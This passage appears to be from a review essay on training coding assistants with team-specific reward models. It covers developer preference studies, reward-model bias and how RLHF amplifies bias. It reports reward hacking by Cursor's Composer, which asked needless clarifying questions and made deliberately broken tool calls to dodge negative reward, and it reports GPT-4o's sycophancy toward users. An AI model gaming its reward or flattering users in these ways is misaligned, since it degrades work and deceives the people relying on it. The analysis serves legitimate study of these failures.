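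A team-specific reward is attractive because its training data come from real use. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Training on live interactions avoids the need to simulate the programmer. It also removes much of the covariate shift between training and use, because each update uses the current model's own outputs.

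Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures for its own product and gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Even if they are accurate, the improvements in quality are modest, and an edit may also persist because nobody looked at it again.

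Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Part of the reward depended on its edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often right, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function. In an earlier case, Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

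Cursor pools its users' reactions, so its reward is not yet specific to a team. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to organisations or types of work whose coding patterns differ from the norm, but they report no results. Fine-tuning a model on one organisation's code can bring gains, though code alone doesn't show which of two outputs the engineers would prefer. If Cursor set a separate reward for each customer, someone would have to monitor each one for reward hacking. A company with 50 engineers produces far less data than Cursor's whole user base, so a problem such as dwindling edits would probably take longer to notice.

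### Bad practice, scarce data and safety

A team-specific reward can entrench bad practice. If a team rarely checks for errors, its reward model may give lower scores to code that includes error checks, and the policy will stop writing them. New engineers who learn from the policy's code then leave out the checks too, and their choices become the next round of training data. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for individuals, whose models might flatter them and reinforce what they already believe.

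Advocates of local rewards can reply that a general model trained on the same team would spread the team's bad habits to everyone, whereas a local model confines them to the team. Barreto and colleagues suggest that developers write rules for collecting data that separate real differences of taste from denials of fact. They also note that the reward can have limited influence. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote up to 40 responses and the personalised reward only chose among them, so the reward couldn't lead to a response the language model wouldn't have written anyway. That protection is weaker when developers use the reward to retrain the model, as Cursor does.

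Scarcity of data is easier to deal with, because a team doesn't have to start from nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, connects the problem of differing annotators to hierarchical models, which estimate each group's preferences partly from its own data and partly from everyone else's. In a simple version, the share of the estimate that comes from the team's own labels is

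T² / (T² + v)

where T is the spread of preferences between companies and v is the squared standard error of the team's own estimate. Suppose companies are indifferent to a feature on average, with a spread of 1 on the reward scale, and a team chooses it in 18 of 20 pairs. Its own data suggest a reward of 2.20, but v is 0.56, so the team's labels get 64% of the weight and the estimate is 1.41. With 200 labels and the same 90% rate, they would get 95% of the weight. A small team therefore starts near the average and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. The same idea might prevent the losses that Barreto and colleagues found with five or fewer choices, since a newcomer's weights would start at the average.

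A team-specific reward helps only if it depends on a few weights. Cursor's method updates the whole model, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that it needs large batches of data, which few engineering teams could produce alone.

Safety is harder to leave to each team. Engineers who find security checks tedious may reject code that includes them, and the people harmed by a data leak are usually customers who had no say in the labels. Barreto and colleagues note that hand-written features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality should be easy to add. A developer could give these features the same weight for every team and let the other weights vary.

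A fixed weight may not be enough, because an insecure program that loses 3 points for safety could gain 4 from features the team likes. Discarding insecure programs before the reward model scores the rest would avoid this, if some test can recognise them. Otherwise the developer needs a separate reward model for safety, trained only on safety labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of mixing labels in HH-RLHF, where some labels record which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The second model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer would need to train one model for each purpose and choose how to combine them.

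The shared safety model would itself be a general reward model, and somebody would have to label its data. If one company's engineers labelled it, any insecure habit they had in common would become part of every team's standard.

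## How much of engineers' judgement is shared between organisations

The four positions differ partly over a factual question, which is how often engineers at different companies would make the same choices. If they nearly always would, one team's labels would suit everyone, and nobody would need to correct them or fit a separate reward for each company. If they often choose differently, careful labelling by one team won't help the others.

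No one has published a count of how often two companies' engineers disagree about the same programs, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies tested whether developers can pick the better program when there is a known answer, or tracked what developers did to generated code after accepting it. Others tested whether an organisation's past code helps a model predict its future code. Only the code-prediction studies compare organisations, and they don't involve preferences.

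### Bugs, speed and security

Liu and colleagues had their 18 developers judge 1,219 pairs of programs in which one was known to be better. In 660 pairs, one program passed a large set of tests and the other failed. In 352, one needed fewer processor instructions. In the other 207, a static analyser, which scans code for known weaknesses without running it, had found a vulnerability in only one program. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority choice was used.

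The headline scores were 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. These count every undecided pair as half right, which makes them hard to interpret. But Liu and colleagues also give the margin that undecided pairs add to each score, so we can separate mistakes from ties:

| Quality judged | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 93% |
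| Efficiency | 69.6% | 19.8% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 3.3% | 74.0% | 87% |

Liu and colleagues report that 15.1% to 40.3% of the tasks remained unsolved. The 40.3% is for security, and nearly all of it comes from ties, where the developers thought the two programs were equally secure. They rarely chose the vulnerable one.

The study doesn't report where the developers worked, so it provides no direct comparison between employers. But where each pair has a known right answer, accuracy limits how much two groups can disagree. If panels at two companies each got 93% of the correctness pairs right, they could disagree on at most 14% of those pairs, however different their house styles were. For efficiency, at 78%, the limit is 44%, which rules out very little. The argument assumes that engineers at the second company are as good at spotting bugs as these developers were. That seems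 reasonable for experienced programmers judging short, self-contained programs, but the assumption is less safe for a large system that only its own team understands.

The security result is a problem for anyone who wants to use engineers' choices as labels. The developers rated most pairs of secure and vulnerable programs as ties, and they reported high or very high confidence in all their verdicts. A company that discarded ties, as preference datasets often do, would keep only about 54 of the 207 pairs. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn little about security, for reasons unrelated to the company's habits.

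Developers can also agree and be wrong. In one pair, both programs ran a command. One passed its command through a shell, which would let an attacker add a second command, and the other did not. All three developers preferred the vulnerable program. In another pair, the task was to count certain lower-case letters, and all three overlooked the words "lower-case".

If engineers elsewhere would make the same mistakes, those mistakes would still end up in a general reward model, and comparing two companies' choices wouldn't reveal them. For security, a company would do better to record the result of a scan than an engineer's choice. The best language model in the study picked the secure program in 99.5% of pairs.

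### Choices without a known answer

A reward model matters most where no test can decide which solution is better, and the same study is much less informative about those cases. To collect developers' own preferences, Liu and colleagues started with 309 problems. A language model wrote eight solutions to each, and they selected the two whose text differed most. Three people judged each pair and could skip ties, and 145 pairs remained at the end.

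Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the other 164 pairs, or 53% of the total, were conflicts between developers and how many were ties or skips. If every developer had picked a side every time, all 164 would be two-to-one splits, and any two developers would have agreed on about 65% of the pairs, below the 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers. If all 164 were ties, no two developers would have disagreed. The published figures are consistent with both cases.

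Language models had trouble predicting even the remaining 145 choices. The best one got 71.7% right, with a margin of error of about seven points. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because both programs in a pair often had real advantages, and the developers' choice was one of several reasonable ones. The models may also have missed something that any good programmer would see.

The study has one more piece of indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues trained their own judges of code, called CodeFavor, without any developer's stated preferences. They took 20,641 training pairs from changes programmers had made to public projects, using a larger language model to discard unclear changes and rewrite the rest. They made another 41,595 by having the larger model improve a smaller model's code. They trained four small models on this data, each in two ways. On average, accuracy rose by about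 10 percentage points on pairs with a known answer, but by only 3.5 points on the developers' own choices.

We would expect this if programmers on many projects agreed on what makes code correct or secure, but agreed little on which program is nicer to use. The evidence is thin, though, because a language model did much of the labelling, the test had only 145 pairs, and some of the gain on security came from models that had previously declined to choose.

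### What developers change after accepting code

Corrections are easier to collect than explicit choices. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 1,141 developers who used an extension for the editor VS Code and had agreed to share their code. The extension suggested code from 20 language models and saved the developer's file at every pause in activity. The resulting dataset of edits, DECODE, has 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 5,831 accepted suggestions.

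A language model sorted the edits into four types, and it matched human raters on 94% of a sample:

| Type of edit | Share of edits | Average time after acceptance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | 59 minutes | Adding a method |
| Improving its quality | 14% | 28 minutes | Closing a bracket |
| Customising it | 10% | 49 minutes | Renaming a variable |
| Removing it | 9% | 24 minutes | Commenting it out |

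(The shares add up to 89%. The sorting scheme also had a label for unchanged lines, which may account for the rest.)

Some quality edits, such as fixing a missing bracket, should suit engineers anywhere. But this type also includes adding comments and tidying the layout, where teams have their own habits, so even the 14% is a mixture of shared and team-specific preferences.

Customising edits mostly adapt code to the file the developer was working in. In one, a developer replaced the name "output" with "output_list" in a line that saved data. A company that treated this edit as a preference would train its reward model to score "output_list" above "output", which is useful only in a program that has a variable named "output_list". The general practice of matching names to the surrounding code probably carries over, but a reward model can learn it only if its input includes that code.

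Changes to what the code does are the most common type and perhaps the most misleading. On average, developers made them an hour after accepting the suggestion. By then, many had presumably moved on to the next part of the task and wanted the code to do something else, so the suggestion may have been a good answer to the original prompt. If so, treating the later version as a better answer to that prompt would record a change of plan as a judgement of quality.

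Liang and colleagues also tested whether some developers' edits help to predict other developers' edits. They trained six small models on 80% of the developers to predict the final version of the code from a suggestion and the developer's first edit, then tested them on a separate 10%. They scored similarity to the real final version with a measure that compares code partly by meaning and has a maximum of 1. Scores rose by 0.17 for customising edits, 0.16 for quality edits and 0.12 for changes of function.

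So developers' edits do have something in common. The similarity may be fairly shallow, because a model can score better just by learning that people usually change very little. The trained models did become more reluctant to change code that a developer had edited, and this caused 26% of their errors on a separate set of test problems. The researchers also split the developers at random, with no record of their employers, so two colleagues could have ended up on opposite sides of the split. The result therefore applies to new people, but not necessarily to new organisations.

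### What people delete instead of fixing

A set of corrections leaves out the suggestions that people gave up on. In DECODE, developers abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes of accepting them, and 21% of first edits removed the code. Even when developers began by customising a suggestion, their next edit removed it 23% of the time. Liang and colleagues excluded suggestions that developers eventually deleted completely, which reduced their training data from 5,831 suggestions to 4,710. The dataset also has no suggestions that developers rejected outright.

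This could bias a company's data towards its own conventions. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions that use the wrong logging library and 100 that have an unsuitable design. Changing the library takes one line, so the engineers fix 95 of those and delete five. Fixing the design means starting again, so they fix ten and delete 90. About 90% of the corrections are then about the library, although half of the faulty suggestions had an unsuitable design. The reward model would learn a lot about a house convention and very little about design, which engineers at other companies probably care about more.

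Breaches of house conventions tend to take little effort to fix, so most companies' logs seem likely to have some tilt of this kind. Customising made up only 10% of the edits in DECODE, so there is no sign there that the tilt is large. But many of the developers in DECODE were analysing data, building websites or collecting data from them, and some may have had no house conventions to follow. A company could reduce the tilt by recording what an engineer writes after deleting a suggestion and pairing it with the deleted suggestion.

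### Code from Apache and Spring

Code has local patterns because programmers reuse the same names and phrases within a file or project. In *On the Localness of Software*, Tu, Su and Devanbu (2014) improved a simple model for predicting code by adding a memory of nearby code.

The best recent evidence at the level of organisations comes from *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025). They studied 100 contributors to the Java projects of Apache, an open-source foundation, and 36 contributors to those of Spring, a family of tools for building Java applications. They first trained a general model on more than 2,000 open-source projects, leaving out the code of the organisation under test, and then trained it further on that organisation's code.

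Each developer's 500 most recent code additions formed the test set, and the model was trained only on older code. The last 3 to 50 tokens of each test addition were hidden, and the score was how often the model restored them exactly.

Training the smallest model, which had 60 million parameters, on the organisation's code significantly improved its predictions for 64% of the 136 developers and made them significantly worse for one. The researchers tested two larger models on 20 of the developers. Predictions from a model with 750 million parameters improved for 70% of them. Those from Code Llama, which has 7 billion parameters, improved for 55%, even though its original training data probably included both organisations' code.

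Among the 50 Apache developers with the least training data of their own, the median gain was only 3.6 percentage points, from a typical starting point of about 26%, so for a typical developer the general model produced nearly nine exact matches for every ten from the specialised model. But three of the 50 gained between 39 and 57 points. Their recent code must have closely resembled something in Apache's earlier code that other projects didn't have.

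Giagnorio and colleagues concluded that the specialised models' gains came from how specific the extra training code was, and not just from how much of it there was. They tested this with the smallest model and 20 developers. They gave the general model as much extra training as the specialised one had received, using code from thousands of other open-source projects. They also cut the organisation's training data to the amount available from the individual developer, to compare the two sources at equal size.

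This is solid evidence that organisations write code differently, but it doesn't show that their engineers judge code differently. The training data contained only what people wrote, with no rejected alternatives, and the test counted a prediction as wrong even if it did the same job in different words. For example, if a hidden line calls a function in Apache's own code, a model that has never seen the function will probably fail to name it. An excellent engineer from another company would probably fail too, but might well approve of the line once shown it.

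The concern with a general reward model is how much an organisation loses when the model is trained on someone else's code, but the experiment measured only how much it gains from adding its own. To measure the loss, the researchers would have had to train a model on Apache's code alone and try it on Spring's developers. Apache is also unusual because its contributors work for many different employers. A company with one codebase and one set of reviewers could have stronger habits.

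GitHub has treated some coding patterns as specific to each company. In August 2024, it began a public test that let companies train their own version of Copilot on their repositories, including their private libraries and internal coding patterns (GitHub, 2024). GitHub expected this to make suggestions more relevant, but that is a claim in a product announcement rather than a measured result.

A model can fail to transfer to a new project even when people mostly agree on the labels. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-project Defect Prediction*, trained models to predict which parts of a program would have bugs, and tested each one on a different project. They tried 622 combinations drawn from 12 applications, and only 3.4% worked well. People at different companies mostly agree about what a bug is, but the signs that pointed to bugs in one project didn't point to them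 in another. These models were far simpler than today's, so the 3.4% figure is a poor guide to how often modern reward models would fail, but a reward model that relies on superficial signs of quality could fail in the same way.

### GitHub's internal volunteers

The closest real example is also from GitHub. To train the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change, GitHub recorded editing sessions from "a set of internal volunteers", presumably employees. A smaller set of high-quality edits produced better models than a larger, less carefully curated set. The first model trained on the sessions also outperformed models without this training. These results support the case for a small, careful group, though the data were examples to imitate rather than preferences.

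*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how two Microsoft teams later trained the successor. It classifies the training data by kind of edit and source dataset, rather than by the people who produced it. In the first phase of reinforcement learning, 50.3% of the 65,914 examples came from the earlier data for next edit suggestions. If that data originated with the volunteers, as seems likely, their habits may have influenced a product that the public uses.

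The teams took their reward from a language model that judged each suggested edit against 14 criteria, and from automatic checks, such as whether the code still compiled. They did not fit a Bradley-Terry model to anyone's choices. The criteria described developer preferences that the teams had identified while building earlier models, for example that an edit should be correct, necessary and in line with what the programmer was doing. In effect, one organisation's engineers wrote down their idea of a good edit and applied it to everyone.

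Over 24 rounds, they then compared the judge's verdicts with records of which earlier suggestions programmers had accepted or dismissed, and revised its instructions. This reduced the number of good edits it failed by 8.4% and the number of bad ones it passed by 1.1%. These small changes could mean that the teams' criteria were already close to what programmers wanted, or that acceptances and dismissals are too noisy to correct the criteria by much. The teams acknowledge that these signals can be noisy, and they measured the improvement on the same examples they had used to make the revisions.

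Microsoft tested the models on randomly chosen VS Code users, most of whom presumably don't work at Microsoft. In the first phase, the new model displayed suggestions 6.77% faster than the system it replaced, with no statistically significant change in how many suggestions people accepted or dismissed. In the second phase, people dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

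These tests show that a standard written inside one company can produce a model that outsiders find usable. They are much weaker evidence that the standard is free of local bias. Each test compared a new model with an earlier one from the same company, so a habit that both had learned would not have affected the result. Even a large change in acceptance would not show whose preferences the model had learned. To find that out, Microsoft would have to compare acceptance among its own engineers with acceptance among engineers elsewhere.

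The work also describes a case where users' reactions corrected the developers' standard. When it was unclear whether a programmer wanted a suggestion, models did better with users if the judge was lenient towards a model that offered none. The developers could learn this from people outside the team without knowing anything about those people's employers.

### Which judgements seem to carry over

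Engineers at different companies probably agree about most bugs in short programs, provided they notice them. The evidence is indirect, but it comes from questions with known answers, and there is no obvious reason why an engineer's employer would make much difference. Agreement about speed is less certain, since even the majority view among three developers was often wrong. When engineers agree about security, it may be mostly because they all miss the problem.

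Names, in-house libraries and recurring patterns are local, as the Apache and Spring results suggest. Conventions for maintainable code seem to be at least partly local too, since developers often rejected CodeRabbit's maintainability comments for conflicting with their project's practices. Nobody has measured whether engineers elsewhere would reject those practices or adopt them once they saw the reasons.

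The largest gap in the evidence concerns judgements about readability, structure, comments and how much error checking is enough. The nearest thing to evidence on these is the 145 preferences that Liu and colleagues collected from one group of 18 people. The gap matters because a company most needs a reward model for these judgements. It can often run a test instead where engineers are most likely to agree, such as on whether a short program works.

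## How a bias passes from the data into the trained model

Engineers at different companies may disagree about house style, but the harm depends on how training changes each team's habits. A habit could fade as the reward model also learns from other people's choices, carry over unchanged, or become stronger in the policy than it was in the engineers. The effect may differ between the two stages of training, when the reward model learns from people's choices and when the policy learns from the reward model.

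### A few hundred pairs can bias a reward model

With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model reproduces a team's habit exactly, which is how the invented logging library got its reward of 2.20. In practice, a developer might mix the team's choices into a much larger public dataset and hope that the other labels outweigh the habit.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with about 71,600 pairs of chatbot answers that clearly differed in quality, and deleted every example that contained a list. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the answers were the same except that the winner had a list and the loser didn't. They did the same for bold text. To test each reward model, they used 200 pairs that differed only in the feature and counted how often the version with the feature scored higher:

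| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Version with a list scored higher | Version with bold text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The top share, 0.70%, is about 500 pairs, and 0.14% is only about 100. The rest of the data contained no lists, so it couldn't counteract the preference for them. Similarly, a public dataset couldn't counteract a preference for a team's private library, because it would contain no comparisons involving that library. Public data could do more to correct habits such as writing long comments, because it contains plenty of comments, and those labels would pull the reward towards other people's taste.

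In the added pairs, the feature was the only difference between the two answers. An engineer's correction often changes more than one thing, because the same edit may fix a fault and switch the logging. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, tested a similar case using maths problems in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. They tied a second feature to correctness in a chosen share of the training pairs. For one bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answer in a more conversational style and the wrong one in a more formal style. For the other, they lengthened the correct answer by appending a rephrased copy.

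They then tested the models on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed, where the wrong answer had the style that correct answers had in training. A model that had learned to check the maths would still do well on the reversed pairs, but one that had learned the style would fail.

The experiment compared an ordinary reward model with Con-J, a language model that writes a short reason and then names the better answer. To train Con-J, Ye and colleagues had it judge each pair several times. They used the judgements that matched the human label as good examples and the rest as bad ones, so the reasons came from the model rather than from people. Biased training data harmed Con-J less than it harmed the ordinary reward model. On the reversed pairs, a version trained to give only the verdict did significantly worse than the full one once the style bias affected more than 20% of the training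 pairs, or the padding bias more than 33%. On ordinary pairs, the reasons made little difference.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the reasons help because the bias affects them less than it affects the verdicts. A model that has to explain its choice must also learn to write sentences about arithmetic errors, and padding an answer doesn't change those sentences much. This is plausible, but the reasons were not always the real basis for the choice. In one example, Con-J picked the answer with the correct sum, but in its reason it described the other answer as accurate and never mentioned the miscalculation. As the judge's verdicts became more accurate with training, its reasons matched them less well.

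The experiment suggests that a habit among a company's engineers does most damage when it nearly always accompanies good code, and that reasons for the engineers' choices can limit the damage. Code review comments might provide those reasons. But an engineer who switches the library out of habit may well write "use the standard logger", in which case the reason contains the same bias as the choice.

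### What the preference data doesn't settle

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. For reward models built on Google's Gemma, five of the ten top answers, on average, were words such as "love" and "harmony", and none were about individual achievement or freedom. Those built on Meta's Llama ranked more words such as "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top. Earlier work found the same contrast between a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

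Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see how much preference data it takes to remove the difference. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

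The result matters here partly because one-word answers to grand questions are so unlike code, and the preference data probably contained little about love or freedom. Where a team's choices provide little evidence, the reward model relies on what it learned in its original training. In the logs where every fix also added the library, any split of the 5.14 points between correctness and the library fitted equally well, so the base model could influence which split the reward model learned. Two companies using different base models could therefore train on the same logs and get different biases, and an odd preference in a reward model doesn't necessarily come from the team.

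In *Reward Model Perspectives*, which covered seven reward models, the choice of model affected agreement with PRISM participants more than the choice of demographic group did. Agreement with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. The models differed in size, base model and training data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the range may also be an artefact of the method, which turns rewards into probabilities. A model whose scores lie far apart will get more extreme probabilities than one with the same ranking but closer scores.

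The same work tested whether a prompt could shift a reward model towards a particular group's opinions. Before each question, the prompt described a member of the group, told the model to answer as one, or gave the group as the answer to a survey question. The effects were small, and most models matched the group's opinions better without the prompt. In a related test, two of the five models became more likely to reward stereotypes. These models output a score and were never trained to follow instructions. A company probably can't remove its engineers' habits from a reward model of this kind by telling it to judge as an outsider would.

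### Memorising the exceptions

A reward model can also learn regularities unrelated to anyone's preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different samples of people from the PRISM data, and did the same with a second dataset. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. If the model predicted a choice well only after training on it, it had memorised that choice instead of learning a rule that covered it.

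In PRISM, the reward model learned to recognise the style of some of the language models that had written the answers and to score that style higher. These were mostly models that people liked too, so the shortcut often worked. When someone preferred an answer from a less popular model, the reward model tended to get the choice wrong unless it had trained on that pair. It also scored longer answers higher by default and had to memorise the cases where people chose the shorter one.

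The other dataset offers a closer parallel to hiring. The reward model did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a second wave. These users differed little from the others in their English or the topics they discussed. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret the result as the model memorising a trait of these users. The users' preferences may also just have been different and harder to predict. In either case, a model trained mostly on people recruited in one way did worse on the choices of people recruited in another.

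These are associations, not proven causes, and five held-out runs per pair give only a rough estimate. But if the pattern holds for code, a team's habits would seem weaker when the reward model is tested on the team's own code than when it is used elsewhere. Suppose the engineers usually favour the logging library but reject it in small scripts. A reward model could memorise the individual rejections and still learn that the library is good in general. It would then favour the library for small scripts at other companies, whose code it has never seen.

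Whether a model exaggerates a pattern in its data also depends on how developers train it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reviews work on image classifiers that linked gender to certain activities more strongly than their training photos did. The exaggeration varied with model size, amount of data and length of training, and adding data didn't steadily reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models they tested chose long answers far more often than people did, which suggests that something similar can happen with preferences.

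### What the policy does with a biased reward

In the next stage, the developer trains the policy to maximise the reward minus the penalty for straying from the original model. The policy that does this best has an exact formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to work out when training makes a behaviour more common:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

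Here π* is the best policy. As before, x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward and π₀ the original model, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The term exp(r/β) is e raised to the power r/β, so it grows quickly with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.)

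Training therefore reweights outputs the original model could already produce. If programs with and without the library are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of using it by e^(2.20/β). The table shows how often the best policy would use the library and how often it would show a feature with a much weaker reward of 0.12.

| β | Library, from 10% of the original model's outputs | Library, from 0.1% | Weak bias of 0.12, from 10% |
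|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 87% | 15% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 27% |

The engineers chose the library 90% of the time when they were shown both versions. At β = 0.5 the policy happens to match them, and with a weaker penalty it uses the library more often than they did. A habit can therefore become stronger in training even if the reward model has measured it perfectly.

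A stricter penalty would weaken the habit, but it would also weaken what the model learns from the team's skill, because the penalty applies regardless of why a program is rewarded. Suppose half of the original model's programs are correct, whether or not they use the library, and correctness adds 2.94 to the reward. At β = 1, the best policy writes correct programs 95% of the time and uses the library 50% of the time. At β = 2, library use falls to 25%, but the share of correct programs also falls, to 81%.

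Developers often set β well below 1. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 with one training algorithm and started at 0.01 with another. Values of β aren't directly comparable between projects, because multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the bottom rows of the table are a better guide to the direction in which the model changes than to the likely result.

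The formula also limits what can spread. An output that has zero probability under the original model stays at zero, and a public language model would almost never write the name of a private package unless the prompt mentioned it. If a company trains a general model without first showing it company code, the library itself is probably its smallest concern. Habits the original model already shows sometimes, such as long comments, extra layers of abstraction or checks for unlikely errors, can increase much more.

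Zhang and colleagues' results with lists and bold text fit this. They had a version of Llama write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained Llama to prefer the best answer to the worst. The original model already used lists and bold text often. Training made both more common overall with each of the four reward models they tried, including one trained without any deliberately biased pairs. That reward model was close to neutral about lists when nothing else differed. Removing every list from its training data hadn't been enough to stop Llama from learning to use them more.

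### The condition for amplification

Real programs that use the library will differ from other programs in many ways, so a single multiplier won't describe them all. Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition. Let p be the share of the original model's outputs that show some behaviour. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those outputs, and m₀ the average over the rest. After training, the share is

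p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

which is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. A behaviour that starts out very rare stays rare unless m₁ is many times larger than m₀, as it is for the library when β is 0.25 or less.

When the penalty is very strict, training favours the outputs with the higher average reward. When it is loose, the few highest rewards matter most and can reverse the result. Suppose 10% of programs use the library before training. A tenth of those get a reward of 4 and the others get 0, while every program without the library gets 1. The library programs have the lower average, 0.4, and at β = 5 their share drops to 9.3%. But at β = 1 it rises to 21%, because the policy produces the programs that score 4 much more often. A company that compares only average rewards before training could therefore expect a habit to shrink and then see it double. Policies are good at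 finding such high-reward outputs, as Cursor discovered when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average reward back to the labels. They use the average log odds that people choose the output with the behaviour, taken over all pairs in which only one output has it. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices correctly, the behaviour gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. A behaviour can win most comparisons and still have negative average log odds. Suppose engineers choose the library 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it causes a crash. The library wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log odds are −0.09. A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences, so a company has a reason to keep comparisons in which a house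 convention clearly failed.

Researchers tested the theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with that answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others, where the reward favoured truth. This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change, and that optimisation doesn't make every bias worse.

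Best-of-N can greatly amplify a small bias. It uses only the order of the scores, so if programs are equally good apart from the library, one that uses the library is chosen whether its advantage is 2.20 or 0.12. When 10% of programs use the library, the best of 16 is a library program 81% of the time. Differences in quality would lower this figure, especially for the smaller advantage.

Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that share it. This applies directly to engineers who correct a coding assistant, since they are judging replies to their own requests. If an engineer wrongly thinks a slow database query is causing a bug, a suggestion that rewrites the query may look better than one that finds the real cause. Having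 a colleague label the pair of replies would help only if the colleague didn't share the mistake.

The paper also derives the smallest change that stops a behaviour from becoming more common, which is to subtract β·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every output that shows it, whenever that number is positive. For the library, with everything else equal, the correction is 2.20, the same as from comparing the team with indifferent outsiders. It would keep the library at 10% of outputs, so it preserves whatever habit the original model had. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction in training, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit mistakes in the software that detects the behaviour.

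### The GPT-4o update

A change to the reward can bring out a bias that another signal was suppressing. This happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

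The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 1 point off for flattery and the ratings add 1.5. If the developer gives them weights of 70% and 30%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.25 points. With equal weights, it raises the reward by 0.25. The change in weights alone reverses the sign of the condition for amplification. A company that adds its engineers' acceptances to an existing reward could cause a similar reversal, even if those acceptances were useful on the whole.

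OpenAI hasn't published the weights, and the ratings were not the only change. The Decoder reported that several training adjustments had combined and that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the effect stronger. The usual evaluations and small user tests didn't reveal a problem. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a bias can reach a finished product, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings alone contributed.

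GPT‑4o's sycophancy is also a reason not to treat a local team as the only source of bias. The ratings came from ChatGPT's users, a far broader pool than any engineering department, and people all over the world enjoy agreement. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default could not capture every preference of 500 million weekly users. That is true, but it doesn't explain this failure very well. A more varied pool can balance out preferences that differ between groups, but not a preference that nearly everyone shares and would, on reflection, rather the model ignored.

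### Can preferences about code change other behaviour?

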